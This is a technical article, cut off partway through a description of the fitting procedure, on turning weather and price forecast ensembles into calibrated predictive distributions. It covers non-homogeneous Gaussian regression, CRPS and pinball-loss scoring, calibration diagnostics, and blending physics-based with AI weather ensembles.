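# Non-homogeneous Gaussian regression and quantile regression averaging: turning ensembles of point forecasts into calibrated predictive distributions

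## Ensembles, predictive distributions and how they are judged

Non-homogeneous Gaussian regression (NGR) and quantile regression averaging (QRA) are statistical methods that turn several point forecasts of the same quantity into a predictive distribution. A point forecast is a single number, such as 21 degrees at noon tomorrow or 64 euros for a megawatt-hour at six in the evening. A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every range of values that the outcome might take. NGR comes from meteorology, where many people call it ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), and QRA comes from electricity price forecasting. Both methods are fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes.

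A set of point forecasts of one quantity is an *ensemble*, and each forecast in the set is a *member*. The *spread* is the variance or standard deviation of the members around their mean. It is usually a poor measure of the uncertainty, so close agreement among the members is not a reliable sign of an accurate forecast. NGR and QRA are ways of correcting the mismatch between spread and uncertainty.

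### Where ensembles come from

Weather centres make ensembles by running a computer model of the atmosphere many times, starting each run from a slightly different estimate of the atmosphere's present state because nobody knows that state exactly. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (Mayer, Baran and colleagues, 2025) describes the 51-member ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). One member is a control run from the best available data, and the other 50 start from slightly altered conditions and use slightly altered versions of the model. These 50 are *exchangeable*, meaning statistically indistinguishable, so a method that learns weights has to give them all the same weight.

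Some weather ensembles are smaller and have distinguishable members. In 2000 the University of Washington ran one regional model five times, each time with starting conditions from a different large-scale forecasting system. Each member's past accuracy could be measured separately, so a method could give the better ones more weight.

Outside meteorology, ensemble members usually come from different statistical models. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of work, that real data rarely follow one simple process, so searching for a single best model is risky, and a pool of models spreads the risk. A forecaster can also build an ensemble from one model by fitting it to several windows of past data, such as the last two months and the last two years. The short window adapts quickly to new conditions, and the long one gives steadier estimates.

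Members of all these ensembles tend to make similar errors. Runs of one weather model share its equations and grid, so if the model makes valleys too warm, every run does too. The same is true of statistical models. Wang and colleagues point out that a forecaster would like the members to fall on opposite sides of the truth, so that their errors cancel, but that this seldom happens because the members draw on overlapping data and similar methods. Each point forecast from a statistical model also estimates only the centre of the distribution, so the scatter of these forecasts reflects differences between the estimates but not the randomness of the outcome itself, which may be most of the uncertainty.

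The ensemble is often biased, with a mean that is systematically too high or too low. It is also often *underdispersed*, meaning that its members are too close together and the outcome falls outside their range too often.

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, measured how often the outcome fell within the range of the five-member Washington ensemble. Five members divide the number line into six gaps, four of them between members. If the outcome behaved like a sixth member, it would land in each gap equally often, and so within the ensemble's range 66⅔% of the time. For two-day forecasts of sea-level pressure in spring 2000, it landed there 53.9% of the time. For surface temperature the figure was 28.7%. The spread did carry some information, since the correlation between the variance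 of the five pressure forecasts and the squared error of their mean was 0.33 over the first half of 2000, but this is far from a usable statement of uncertainty.

Removing the bias does not fix this. When the same researchers corrected each member separately, using the previous 40 days, the members moved closer together, and their range for pressure then contained only 40.7% of the outcomes. The correction has to adjust the ensemble's width as well as its centre. Such corrections are called *post-processing*. The forecaster collects past ensembles and their outcomes (the *training window*), estimates how the outcome relates to the ensemble, and applies that relation to the next ensemble. This assumes that tomorrow's errors will resemble those in the training window.

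### Calibration and sharpness

Most of the field now judges post-processed forecasts by the standard for predictive distributions set out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007). *Calibration* is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so events with a forecast probability of 30% should happen about 30% of the time. It depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes. *Sharpness* is the narrowness of the predictive distributions and depends only on the forecasts. The goal is "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration".

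The order of calibration and sharpness matters because either is easy to achieve without the other. A forecaster can get a sharp but worthless distribution by drawing it narrowly around a guess, or a calibrated one that gives no information specific to tomorrow by repeating the long-run record of outcomes.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery illustrated the second case with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round they drew μ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, then the outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that second curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. The 90% prediction intervals of the ideal forecaster contained 90.0% of the outcomes, and those of the climatological forecaster 90.7%. The two forecasters are equally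 well calibrated, but the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide and the climatological forecaster's 4.65.

### Histograms and coverage

The usual check of an ensemble's calibration is the *rank histogram*. For each forecast occasion, one sorts the members from lowest to highest and records the outcome's rank among them. With five members there are six possible ranks. The histogram shows how often each rank occurred over many occasions. If the outcome behaves like one more member, the bars are about equal in height.

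For a full predictive distribution, the counterpart is the *probability integral transform* (PIT), the probability the forecast assigned to values no higher than the outcome. A PIT value of 0.28 means the outcome fell at the 28th percentile of the distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, their PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Departures from a flat histogram hint at the fault:

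- A U shape, with too many outcomes at both ends, usually means distributions that are too narrow.
- A hump in the middle means distributions that are too wide.
- A slope means bias. If the bars rise to the right, outcomes keep landing high in the distribution, so the forecasts run too low.

*Coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval, is a coarser form of the same check. In a PIT histogram with 20 bars, the middle 18 give the coverage of the central 90% interval and the middle ten give that of the central 50% interval. Coverage alone can hide a fault, since an interval that is too wide and in the wrong place may still contain 90% of outcomes, with every miss on the same side.

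Hamill (2001), in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*, showed that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery included a forecaster of this kind in their simulation. In each round it picks at random one of three wrong distributions: one centred half a unit too high, one centred half a unit too low, and one with the right centre but too large a variance (1.69). The errors offset one another, so the PIT histogram looks flat. A U-shaped histogram can also come from an ensemble with reasonable spread if it is too warm on some days and too cold on others, because outcomes then collect at both ends. Histograms are better at revealing faults than at showing that there are none, and they cannot rank two methods that both look fairly flat.

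### Two scores: the CRPS and the pinball loss

For a ranking one needs a number. The most common choice is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), a penalty on a whole predictive distribution, for which lower is better. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and let $y$ be the outcome that occurred. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

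The term $\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}$ is 0 for $z$ below the outcome $y$ and 1 otherwise. This is the distribution function a forecaster with perfect hindsight would have issued, and the CRPS integrates the squared difference between it and the actual forecast. The score has the same unit as the forecast quantity, such as degrees or euros. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so point forecasts and distributions can be compared on the same scale. The CRPS is also *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the distribution they believe. For a Gaussian the integral has a closed form, which is convenient for fitting NGR.

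An equivalent formula shows what the score rewards. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast distribution, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'| .$$

The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome, and the second lowers the score to allow for the forecast's spread. For an ensemble, *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) takes both averages over the members. Suppose two members forecast 10 and 14 degrees and the outcome is 13. The distances to the outcome are 3 and 1, with a mean of 2. The four ordered pairs of members, counting each member paired with itself, are 0, 4, 4 and 0 degrees apart, with a mean of 2, and half of that is 1. The CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1 degree.

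In the simulation above, the average CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.78 for the climatological one. Hamill's forecaster, whose histogram showed no obvious problem, had 0.61, so the CRPS can distinguish between forecasters when the histogram cannot.

The other score judges a single quantile. The quantile at level τ is the value below which the outcome should fall with probability τ. For a quantile forecast $q$ and an outcome $y$, the *pinball loss* is

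$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

At level 0.9, an outcome 10 units above the forecast gives a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and an outcome 10 units below gives a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. At a general level τ, raising the forecast $q$ slightly reduces the loss by τ per unit when the outcome lies above $q$ and increases it by 1 − τ per unit when the outcome lies below. These changes balance on average when the probability of an outcome below $q$ is exactly τ, so the true quantile has the lowest expected loss. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) states this property for any continuously distributed outcome.

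The CRPS and the pinball loss are closely related. If $Q(\tau)$ is the quantile of $F$ at level τ, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\tau\bigl(y,Q(\tau)\bigr)\,d\tau .$$

*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this by a change of variables. It also follows from a direct count. Consider a short stretch of the axis at a point $z$ above the outcome. In the CRPS it contributes $(1-F(z))^2$ per unit of length. In the pinball integral it counts once for every level whose quantile lies beyond $z$. Those are the levels above $F(z)$, and each charges 1 − τ per unit, so together they charge

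$$\int_{F(z)}^1(1-\tau)\,d\tau=\tfrac12\,(1-F(z))^2 .$$

At a point $z$ below the outcome, each level $\tau$ up to $F(z)$ contributes $\tau$. These contributions integrate to $\tfrac12 F(z)^2$, which is again half of the CRPS contribution at $z$, so the integral is multiplied by 2 to give the CRPS.

The two-member ensemble's quantile is 10 for every level up to 0.5 and 14 for every level above. With an outcome of 13, the lower levels contribute 3τ, which integrates to 0.375, and the upper levels contribute 1 − τ, which integrates to 0.125. The sum is 0.5, and twice that is 1 degree, as before.

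In practice one replaces the integral by an average over a grid of levels, and *CRPS Learning* (2021) names the 99 percentiles as a popular grid. Many authors drop the factor 2 and report the average pinball loss, which is about half the corresponding CRPS, so anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check whether the factor is included.

### Splitting the score, and the skill score

A poor CRPS may come from bad calibration or from a lack of information, and a split of the average score tells the two apart:

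$$\text{mean CRPS}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

*Uncertainty* is the score of a constant forecast that always gives the overall distribution of outcomes. It depends only on the outcomes and measures how hard the problem is. The other two terms use a recalibrated version of each forecast, which is the distribution of the outcomes that followed similar forecasts. *Reliability* is how much recalibration would lower the score, so a small value is good. *Resolution* is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant one, so a large value is good.

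Two predictive distributions are almost never identical, so it is hard to decide which forecasts to treat as alike. For ensembles, the most popular solution is Hersbach's decomposition (2000). For each gap between neighbouring members, it compares the nominal probability of an outcome below that gap with the observed frequency, squares the difference and weights it by the average width of the gap. Leutbecher (2016), in the training notes *Ensemble Verification II*, adds that the resulting reliability term is related to the rank histogram but not identical to it. Hersbach's resolution term is the remainder, and it can be negative, which makes no sense for a measure of information. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, proposed a decomposition whose terms are never negative. It recalibrates the forecasts in a way that respects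 their order, so that a higher forecast distribution never gets a lower recalibrated one.

Reliability figures from different splits of the CRPS are not comparable. For one-day forecasts of rainfall at Frankfurt Airport from a 52-member ensemble, the mean CRPS was 0.75 millimetres and the uncertainty term was 1.21. The reliability term was 0.08 in a lightly modified version of Hersbach's split and 0.34 in the split of Arnold and colleagues, so resolution was 0.54 and 0.80 respectively. Across four European cities, Arnold and colleagues found that the raw ensembles discriminated very well between wetter and drier days but were poorly calibrated. Post-processing has most to offer in this situation, because the ensemble already contains the information and only the probabilities need correcting.

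A *skill score* puts the CRPS on a scale without units, by comparison with a reference forecast:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{mean CRPS of the method}}{\text{mean CRPS of the reference}} .$$

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast as good as the reference has 0, and a worse one has a negative score. The CRPS skill score is one of ECMWF's principal headline scores. Against the constant forecast, the Frankfurt ensemble has a skill of 1 − 0.75/1.21, or about 0.38. Its skill would be lower against a stronger reference, so a skill score means little unless the reference is known.

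NGR predicts a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted combination of the ensemble members and whose variance can increase with their spread. QRA builds the distribution from separately estimated quantiles, each a linear combination of the point forecasts fitted by minimising the pinball loss.

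## How non-homogeneous Gaussian regression builds a distribution

NGR grew out of ordinary linear regression. Since the 1970s meteorologists have used regression to correct the point forecasts of weather models, a practice called model output statistics, which is why NGR is also known as ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). An ordinary regression also yields a simple predictive distribution, a Gaussian centred on the regression estimate whose variance is the average squared error over the training window. This width is about right on average, but it is the same every day, whether or not the ensemble members agree. NGR lets the variance rise with the ensemble spread. It is called *non-homogeneous* because its error variance differs from case to case.

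### The equation and its coefficients

Let $x_1,\dots,x_M$ be the members, $S^2$ their variance and $Y$ the outcome. The NGR predictive distribution is

$$Y\sim\mathcal N\bigl(a+b_1x_1+\dots+b_Mx_M,\;\; c+d\,S^2\bigr).$$

The coefficients come from the training window, usually as the values that give the lowest average CRPS there.

The constant $a$ corrects bias. If a weather model runs two degrees too warm and its weights sum to one, $a$ is near −2. The weights $b_1,\dots,b_M$ depend on how well each member did in the training window and how much information it adds to the others. If they sum to less than one, $a$ also has to make up the shortfall in the forecast. In one pressure forecast from the founding study, the weights summed to 0.87 and $a$ was 130 millibars. Sea-level pressure is about 1,000 millibars, so the members supplied about 870 millibars and $a$ supplied most of the rest.

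The coefficient $c$ is the variance that remains even when all members agree. It covers errors that every member shares and local weather too small for the model's grid. The coefficient $d$ sets how strongly the predictive variance depends on the ensemble variance $S^2$. With $c=0$ and $d=1$, the two variances would be equal. Papers differ in whether they divide by $M$ or $M-1$ when computing $S^2$. The choice doesn't affect the forecast, because the fitted $d$ compensates for it, but it makes values of $d$ from different papers not quite comparable for small ensembles.

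Both $c$ and $d$ must be non-negative. A negative $d$ would narrow the predictive distribution as the members disagree more, and a negative value of either could make the variance negative, which is impossible. A common way to enforce this is to write $c=\gamma^2$ and $d=\delta^2$ and fit $\gamma$ and $\delta$, which can take any real value.

If spread and error were unrelated in the training window, the estimate of $d$ is near zero. NGR then reduces to ordinary regression with a constant variance, so including the spread term does little harm. The ensemble mean may still be an excellent forecast when $d$ is small.

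Take an ensemble of temperature forecasts with mean 12.0 degrees and variance 0.64, and suppose that fitting has given a single weight $b=0.95$ on the mean, with $a=0.5$, $c=1.0$ and $d=1.2$. Then

$$\text{mean}=0.5+0.95\times12.0=11.9,\qquad \text{variance}=1.0+1.2\times0.64=1.768 .$$

The standard deviation is 1.33 degrees, so the 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, runs from about 9.7 to 14.1 degrees. A Gaussian with the raw ensemble mean and variance would give 10.7 to 13.3. The two means are nearly the same, but the chance of a temperature above 14 degrees rises from 0.6% under the raw Gaussian to almost 6%.

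With these coefficients, NGR leaves a mean forecast of 10 degrees unchanged, lowers warmer forecasts a little and raises colder ones, which is sensible if the weather model exaggerates departures from normal. The width of the predictive distribution also changes proportionally less from day to day than the raw spread does. The 90% interval is 3.6 degrees wide when the ensemble standard deviation is 0.4 degrees and 6.6 degrees wide when it is 1.6 degrees. The spread quadruples but the interval does not quite double, because $c$ contributes the same amount every day.

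### Weights: exchangeable, redundant and negative members

The 50 perturbed members of the ECMWF ensemble are exchangeable, so member 17 today has no more in common with member 17 from yesterday than with any other member from yesterday. Separate weights would only fit noise in the training data. Forecasters therefore set $b_1=\dots=b_M$, which reduces the mean to $a+b\,\bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the ensemble mean. If an ensemble contains several groups, each group gets one weight. For example, Mayer and colleagues gave one coefficient to ECMWF's control run and another to the mean of the 50 perturbed members. *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2014) reports that using the variance of the group means instead of the full ensemble variance made the forecasts worse.

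When the ensemble members are distinguishable, giving each its own weight can improve the forecast. On the five-member University of Washington ensemble, Gneiting and colleagues found that forcing equal weights made the error scores up to 7% worse.

When each member has its own weight, some weights come out negative. Taken literally, a negative weight means that a higher pressure forecast from that member lowers the predicted pressure. Negative weights arise from collinearity, meaning that members' forecasts rise and fall together. Three of the five Washington members took their starting conditions from systems of the same American centre, and over one training window their forecasts correlated at 0.93 to 0.97. With predictors this similar, the data hardly determine how to divide the weight between them. A large positive weight on one and a negative weight on the other fit almost as well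 as two moderate ones, and small changes in the training data can change which weights are chosen.

Gneiting and colleagues removed negative weights in a variant they called EMOS+. They fitted the full equation, set any negative weight to zero, recomputed the ensemble variance from the remaining members, and refitted until no weight was negative. For a forecast of pressure at Hope Airport in British Columbia, issued on 25 May 2000, the first fit gave the five members weights of 0.38, 0.36, −0.16, 0.01 and 0.29. When they dropped the third member, the fourth member's weight fell to −0.09, so they dropped that member too. The final weights were 0.31, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0.25, so only the most accurate of the three related members kept a positive weight.

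A good member can get a zero weight. If two members are accurate but nearly identical, adding a less accurate but independent third to one of them may help more than using both. The constraint did not reduce accuracy in the study, and an ordinary NGR on the three remaining pressure members scored as well as one on all five. One of the two discarded members was permanently dropped from the Washington ensemble that August.

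Dropping redundant members from the five-member equation also changed the estimates of $d$, from negligible on most days of the test period to mostly above zero. A near-zero $d$ can therefore result from which members are in the ensemble, so it is weak evidence that the ensemble spread has no predictive value.

Feldmann, Scheuerer and Thorarinsdottir (2014), in *Spatial postprocessing of ensemble forecasts for temperature using nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression*, used a quicker way to avoid negative weights. They wrote each weight as a square, $b_m=\beta_m^2$, so only one fit is needed.

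### The founding study

Gneiting and colleagues tested the method on 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure and surface temperature over the north-western United States and British Columbia. The forecasts came from the Washington ensemble, which ran on 102 days between January and June 2000. For each forecast, they fitted the coefficients to the 40 most recent days with data, pooling all stations. They tested on the 39 forecast days from 24 April to 30 June.

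For pressure, the root-mean-square error of the point forecast fell 9%, from 2.73 millibars for the raw ensemble mean to 2.48 for the NGR mean, and the mean absolute error fell 7%. The paper's abstract reports these as gains over the bias-corrected ensemble, but the errors in its tables give gains of 8% and 5% over that ensemble. For temperature, the root-mean-square error fell from 3.18 to 2.91 degrees, but correcting each member's bias had already reduced it to 2.95. Weighting the members therefore improved the pressure forecast but made little difference for temperature.

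The bigger change was in the distributions. The table gives the CRPS and the coverage and average width of the central 66⅔% interval, which corresponds to the five-member range. For the two ensembles, the CRPS is computed from a Gaussian fitted to the members.

| Forecast | Coverage (%) | Width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pressure (millibars)* | | | |
| Recent observations only | 67.0 | 11.83 | 3.32 |
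| Raw ensemble | 53.9 | 3.93 | 1.61 |
| Bias-corrected ensemble | 40.7 | 2.77 | 1.66 |
| NGR | 65.9 | 4.71 | 1.39 |
| *Temperature (degrees)* | | | |
| Raw ensemble | 28.7 | 2.55 | 2.07 |
| Bias-corrected ensemble | 31.1 | 2.44 | 1.89 |
| NGR | 68.6 | 5.43 | 1.61 |

NGR brought coverage close to 66⅔% for both pressure and temperature, and its CRPS was about 15% lower than that of the bias-corrected ensemble. To reach that coverage, its intervals had to be 20% wider than the ensemble range for pressure and more than twice as wide for temperature. The bias-corrected pressure ensemble had a narrower range than the raw one and scored worse.

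In 28% of the pressure forecasts, the NGR interval was shorter than the range of the raw ensemble. At Hope Airport, the members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, while the NGR interval was 1007.3 to 1011.9. In that training window $d$ was zero to two decimals, so the members' wide disagreement had no effect on the width of the interval.

The test was small, covering only 39 days in one spring. It used thousands of observations but far fewer independent cases, because neighbouring stations have similar weather, especially pressure. Every site also had the same coefficients. Feldmann and colleagues tried a locally adaptive version that enters each forecast as a departure from the site's recent average and multiplies the constant $c$ by the site's past squared error, so that the same coefficients give different distributions in a valley and on a plain.

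### A parallel proposal, and how much the spread is worth

In 2004 Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann, in *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration*, had put forward almost the same model. They worked in risk modelling and wanted something simple for the market in weather derivatives, contracts whose payout depends on the temperature. Their version is

$$T\sim\mathcal N\bigl(\alpha+\beta m,\;\gamma+\delta s\bigr),$$

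where $m$ is the ensemble mean and $s$ the ensemble standard deviation, and the second entry is the *standard deviation* of the forecast, where Gneiting and colleagues modelled the variance. Later authors use both forms. Jewson and colleagues fitted theirs by maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable.

Their data were one year of ECMWF ensemble forecasts of daily mean temperature at Heathrow Airport, with 51 members and the seasonal cycle removed. On average, the fit widened the spread about fourfold at the shortest lead time, twofold a day later, and by a factor of about 1.2 at long lead times. It also damped the day-to-day changes in spread. The raw ensemble implied that the uncertainty varied predictably by 20% to 55% of its average. After calibration the figure was 5% to 20%, which they thought was small enough for some users to treat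 the uncertainty as constant. The results come from one site and from the same year used to fit the coefficients, so they describe that year more than they test the method.

A follow-up by Jewson, *Comparing the ensemble mean and the ensemble standard deviation*, found that the ensemble mean was 10 to 20 times as useful as the spread for probabilistic temperature forecasts at medium lead times, and roughly 100 times as useful at the longest lead time. Most of what NGR achieves for temperature therefore comes from a good centre and a realistic average width, with a smaller contribution from adjusting the width to each day's spread.

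### Other quantities, other distributions

A Gaussian suits temperature and pressure but fits wind speed and rainfall poorly, because it gives some probability to values below zero and the same weight to both tails. The more general method, non-homogeneous regression, replaces the Gaussian with a distribution of the right shape, whose location and scale still depend on the ensemble.

For wind speed the standard choice is a normal distribution *truncated* at zero. One removes the part below zero and scales up the rest so that it again has total probability one:

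$$F(z)=\frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)},\qquad z\ge 0,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $\mu=a+b\bar x$ and $\sigma^2=c+dS^2$. With $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=2$ metres per second, 16% of the Gaussian lies below zero. After truncation the mean of the forecast is about 2.6, so $\mu$ is no longer the mean.

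The truncated normal still has a thin upper tail, which is the part that matters in a storm. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir (2013), in *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, tried the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which statisticians use for maxima and which can have a heavy right tail. They forecast the daily maximum wind speed at 228 German stations for a year. The ensemble variance was not a useful predictor for this distribution, so its location and scale both depended on the ensemble mean alone, and the forecast widened as the mean increased. The GEV distribution can assign some probability to negative wind speeds, but that probability exceeded 1% in only about one case in a thousand. Their best model for high winds used a truncated normal when the ensemble median was low and a GEV distribution when it was above a threshold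 of 7 to 8 metres per second. Other authors have used log-normal and gamma distributions, and *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid* (2015) adds a truncated logistic, which resembles the truncated normal but has heavier tails.

Rain needs a different treatment because many days have none, and a truncated distribution would give those days zero probability. *Censoring* moves all the probability below zero onto zero, so a Gaussian with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=2$ would become a forecast with a 16% chance of no rain and an unchanged curve above zero. A single set of coefficients then determines both the forecast chance of rain and the forecast amounts. Scheuerer's *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013) censors a GEV distribution in this way, since rainfall amounts are strongly skewed and occasionally very large. *Skill of global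 raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) shows such a forecast for a five-day total at Ouagadougou in Burkina Faso, with a tiny probability of no rain and a one-in-ten chance of more than 174 millimetres. In *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model*, Baran and Nemoda (2015) used a gamma distribution, which has no values below zero, so they shifted it to the left before censoring it.

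Solar power has limits at both ends, zero and the capacity of the plant. Mayer and colleagues divided output by capacity and censored a normal distribution at 0 and at 1. They linked the scale to the spread through a logarithm:

$$\sigma=\exp\bigl(\beta_0+\beta_1\log S^2\bigr)=e^{\beta_0}\,(S^2)^{\beta_1}.$$

The scale is positive for any values of the coefficients, so they can be fitted without constraints. At $\beta_1=0$ the scale does not depend on the ensemble spread, and at $\beta_1=\tfrac12$ it is proportional to the ensemble standard deviation.

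Censored distributions can also handle solar irradiance at night, because they can put all their probability on zero. With a truncated distribution, a forecaster has to specify the hours with positive irradiance for each place and season, as *Machine learning-based probabilistic forecasting of solar irradiance in Chile* (2024) points out. *A two-step machine learning approach to statistical post-processing of weather forecasts* (2022) uses a censored model and adds the share of ensemble members that forecast exactly zero as a predictor of the location. This distinguishes an ensemble of uniformly dim forecasts from one where half the members forecast darkness and half forecast bright sun. The paper also compared censored logistic and censored normal distributions and found almost no difference.

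Even temperature is not always Gaussian. In mountains, valley winds that the weather model cannot resolve may leave lopsided errors. In *Skewed logistic distribution for statistical temperature post-processing in mountainous areas*, Gebetsberger, Stauffer and colleagues (2019) compared a Gaussian, a logistic and a skewed logistic distribution, whose asymmetry could vary with the season. They used 27 sites in central Europe: 12 within the Alps, six in the foreland and nine on flat plains. At an Alpine valley site, the logistic gave narrower 80% intervals than the Gaussian, most clearly at night, and more even calibration across the day. The logistic has heavier tails, but at equal variance its central 80% is about 5% narrower than the Gaussian's, while its central 99% is about 13% wider. A Gaussian fitted to data with a few large errors becomes too wide in the middle.

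### Distributional regression networks

All of these models fix in advance how the distribution's parameters depend on the ensemble, generally as linear functions of its mean and spread. This makes it hard to add other predictors. Cloud cover, soil moisture or station altitude may well matter, but each adds coefficients, and with many coefficients the model starts to fit noise.

The *distributional regression network*, introduced by Rasp and Lerch (2018) in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, replaces the linear links with a neural network. It outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian and, like NGR, is trained to minimise the CRPS. The inputs were the ensemble mean and standard deviation of temperature and many other weather variables, along with facts about the station. Each station also had an embedding, two numbers learned in training, which allows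 one network to serve all stations and still correct each of them differently.

Rasp and Lerch forecast temperature two days ahead at about 500 German stations throughout 2016. The raw ensemble had a mean CRPS of 1.16 degrees. After training on 2015 alone, their results allow a fairly clean account of where the improvement came from:

- NGR with one set of coefficients for all stations scored 1.01. A network without a hidden layer, given the same two inputs, is nearly the same model and also scored 1.01.
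- NGR with separate coefficients for each station scored 0.90.
- Station-by-station NGR with extra predictors scored 0.85. It used boosting, a procedure that adds predictors gradually and stops before the equation fits noise.
- The full network, with extra predictors, embeddings and one hidden layer, scored 0.82.

With nine years of training data the last two improved to 0.80 and 0.78, while plain NGR did not improve. Adding a hidden layer did not help when the only inputs were the mean and spread of the temperature ensemble, so a linear model is good enough for these two. The network's advantage comes from the additional information and the way its inputs combine. The spread was among the unimportant inputs. Its correlation with the forecast error was only 0.15, and post-processing almost doubled the spread, mostly by adding a roughly constant amount, which is what $c$ does in the NGR equation.

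The network needs more training data than NGR and does not always outperform it. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, again used German stations but withheld 30% of them from training. With only the ensemble mean and spread as inputs, station-by-station NGR had a CRPS almost 15% lower than the network's at the stations with past observations. With 41 predictors, boosted NGR scored 0.78 at those stations and the network 0.79. At the withheld stations, the network scored 0.87 and the station-by-station equation 1.07, because coefficients fitted to one place transfer poorly to others. Forecasters have the strongest reason to use a network when they need a distribution for a place without weather observations.

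Like NGR, the network achieves calibration by widening its intervals. *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (Baran and Mihalina, 2026) adds a penalty on interval width to the CRPS during training, to encourage the network to predict more accurate means. On temperature forecasts for 122 European stations, the intervals became 8.2% to 12.5% narrower, with no loss in CRPS and slightly lower coverage. The penalised score is no longer proper because it favours a distribution narrower than the true one, so its users have to monitor coverage and keep the penalty small.

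### Physics-based and AI ensembles in one blend

Since about 2023, weather models trained on past data have competed with those that solve the equations of the atmosphere. Several now produce ensembles, which also need post-processing. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) examines three such systems, two purely AI and one hybrid, and finds that their intervals were mostly too narrow, especially for extremes. NGR, the baseline, generally improved the calibration. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) applies the truncated normal version of NGR to ECMWF's physics-based and AI wind ensembles at more than 9,000 stations, with one shared weight for the 50 members of each ensemble. This considerably narrowed the gap between the two systems.

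The equations do not depend on how the members were produced, so a forecaster can use NGR to calibrate different kinds of ensembles in the same way before combining them. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, did this with the post-processing software of the Met Office, the British weather service. The ensembles were the Met Office's physics-based global system, MOGREPS-G, with 36 members, and ECMWF's AI system, AIFS-CRPS, with 50. For each UK site and lead time, they fitted a separate Gaussian to each ensemble, with mean $a_0+a_1\bar x$ and variance $b_0+b_1s^2$, where $s$ is the ensemble standard deviation.

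They then drew new members from each calibrated distribution, counted the share above each of 41 temperatures between −10 and 30 degrees, and blended the two sets of probabilities by averaging them with equal weight. Calibration improved both ensembles at all lead times, by similar amounts, and blending calibrated ensembles gave a lower CRPS than blending raw ones.

Part of the gain comes from averaging as such. For two forecast distributions $F_1$ and $F_2$ with equal weights, the CRPS of the blend is

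$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CRPS}_1+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CRPS}_2-\tfrac14\int\bigl(F_1(z)-F_2(z)\bigr)^2dz ,$$

so a blend is never worse than the average of its parts, and it gains more the more they differ. In a separate experiment with unequal weights and no NGR, this last term cut the CRPS by about 12% two days ahead when the AI ensemble joined the Met Office's regional one, but by only about 9% when it joined ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble. The AI model had trained on data that ECMWF's physics-based model helped to produce, which may explain why their errors are more alike.

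However, blending two calibrated forecasts can give a distribution that is too wide. If one forecast is a Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 1 and the other is a Gaussian with mean 12 and variance 1, averaging the two distributions gives a mean of 11 and a variance of 2, because the distance between the means adds to the width. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues took percentiles of the blended distribution, treated them as ensemble members, and applied NGR a second time. This lowered the CRPS again, mainly at short lead times. They trained on a single month, October 2024, so they had at most 31 pairs of forecast and outcome to estimate the four coefficients at each site and lead time.

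## Fitting non-homogeneous Gaussian regression

NGR often has only four coefficients, and a computer fits them in seconds. The quality of the forecasts still depends on which score the fit minimises and which past forecasts and outcomes it uses.

### The procedure

Gneiting and colleagues fitted NGR in four steps, and most later work keeps to them:

1. Collect past ensembles and their outcomes for the lead time in question. For a 48-hour forecast issued on 30 June 2000, the latest usable ensemble was that of 28 June, whose outcome had only just arrived.
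2. Write the average CRPS over these pairs as a function of the coefficients.
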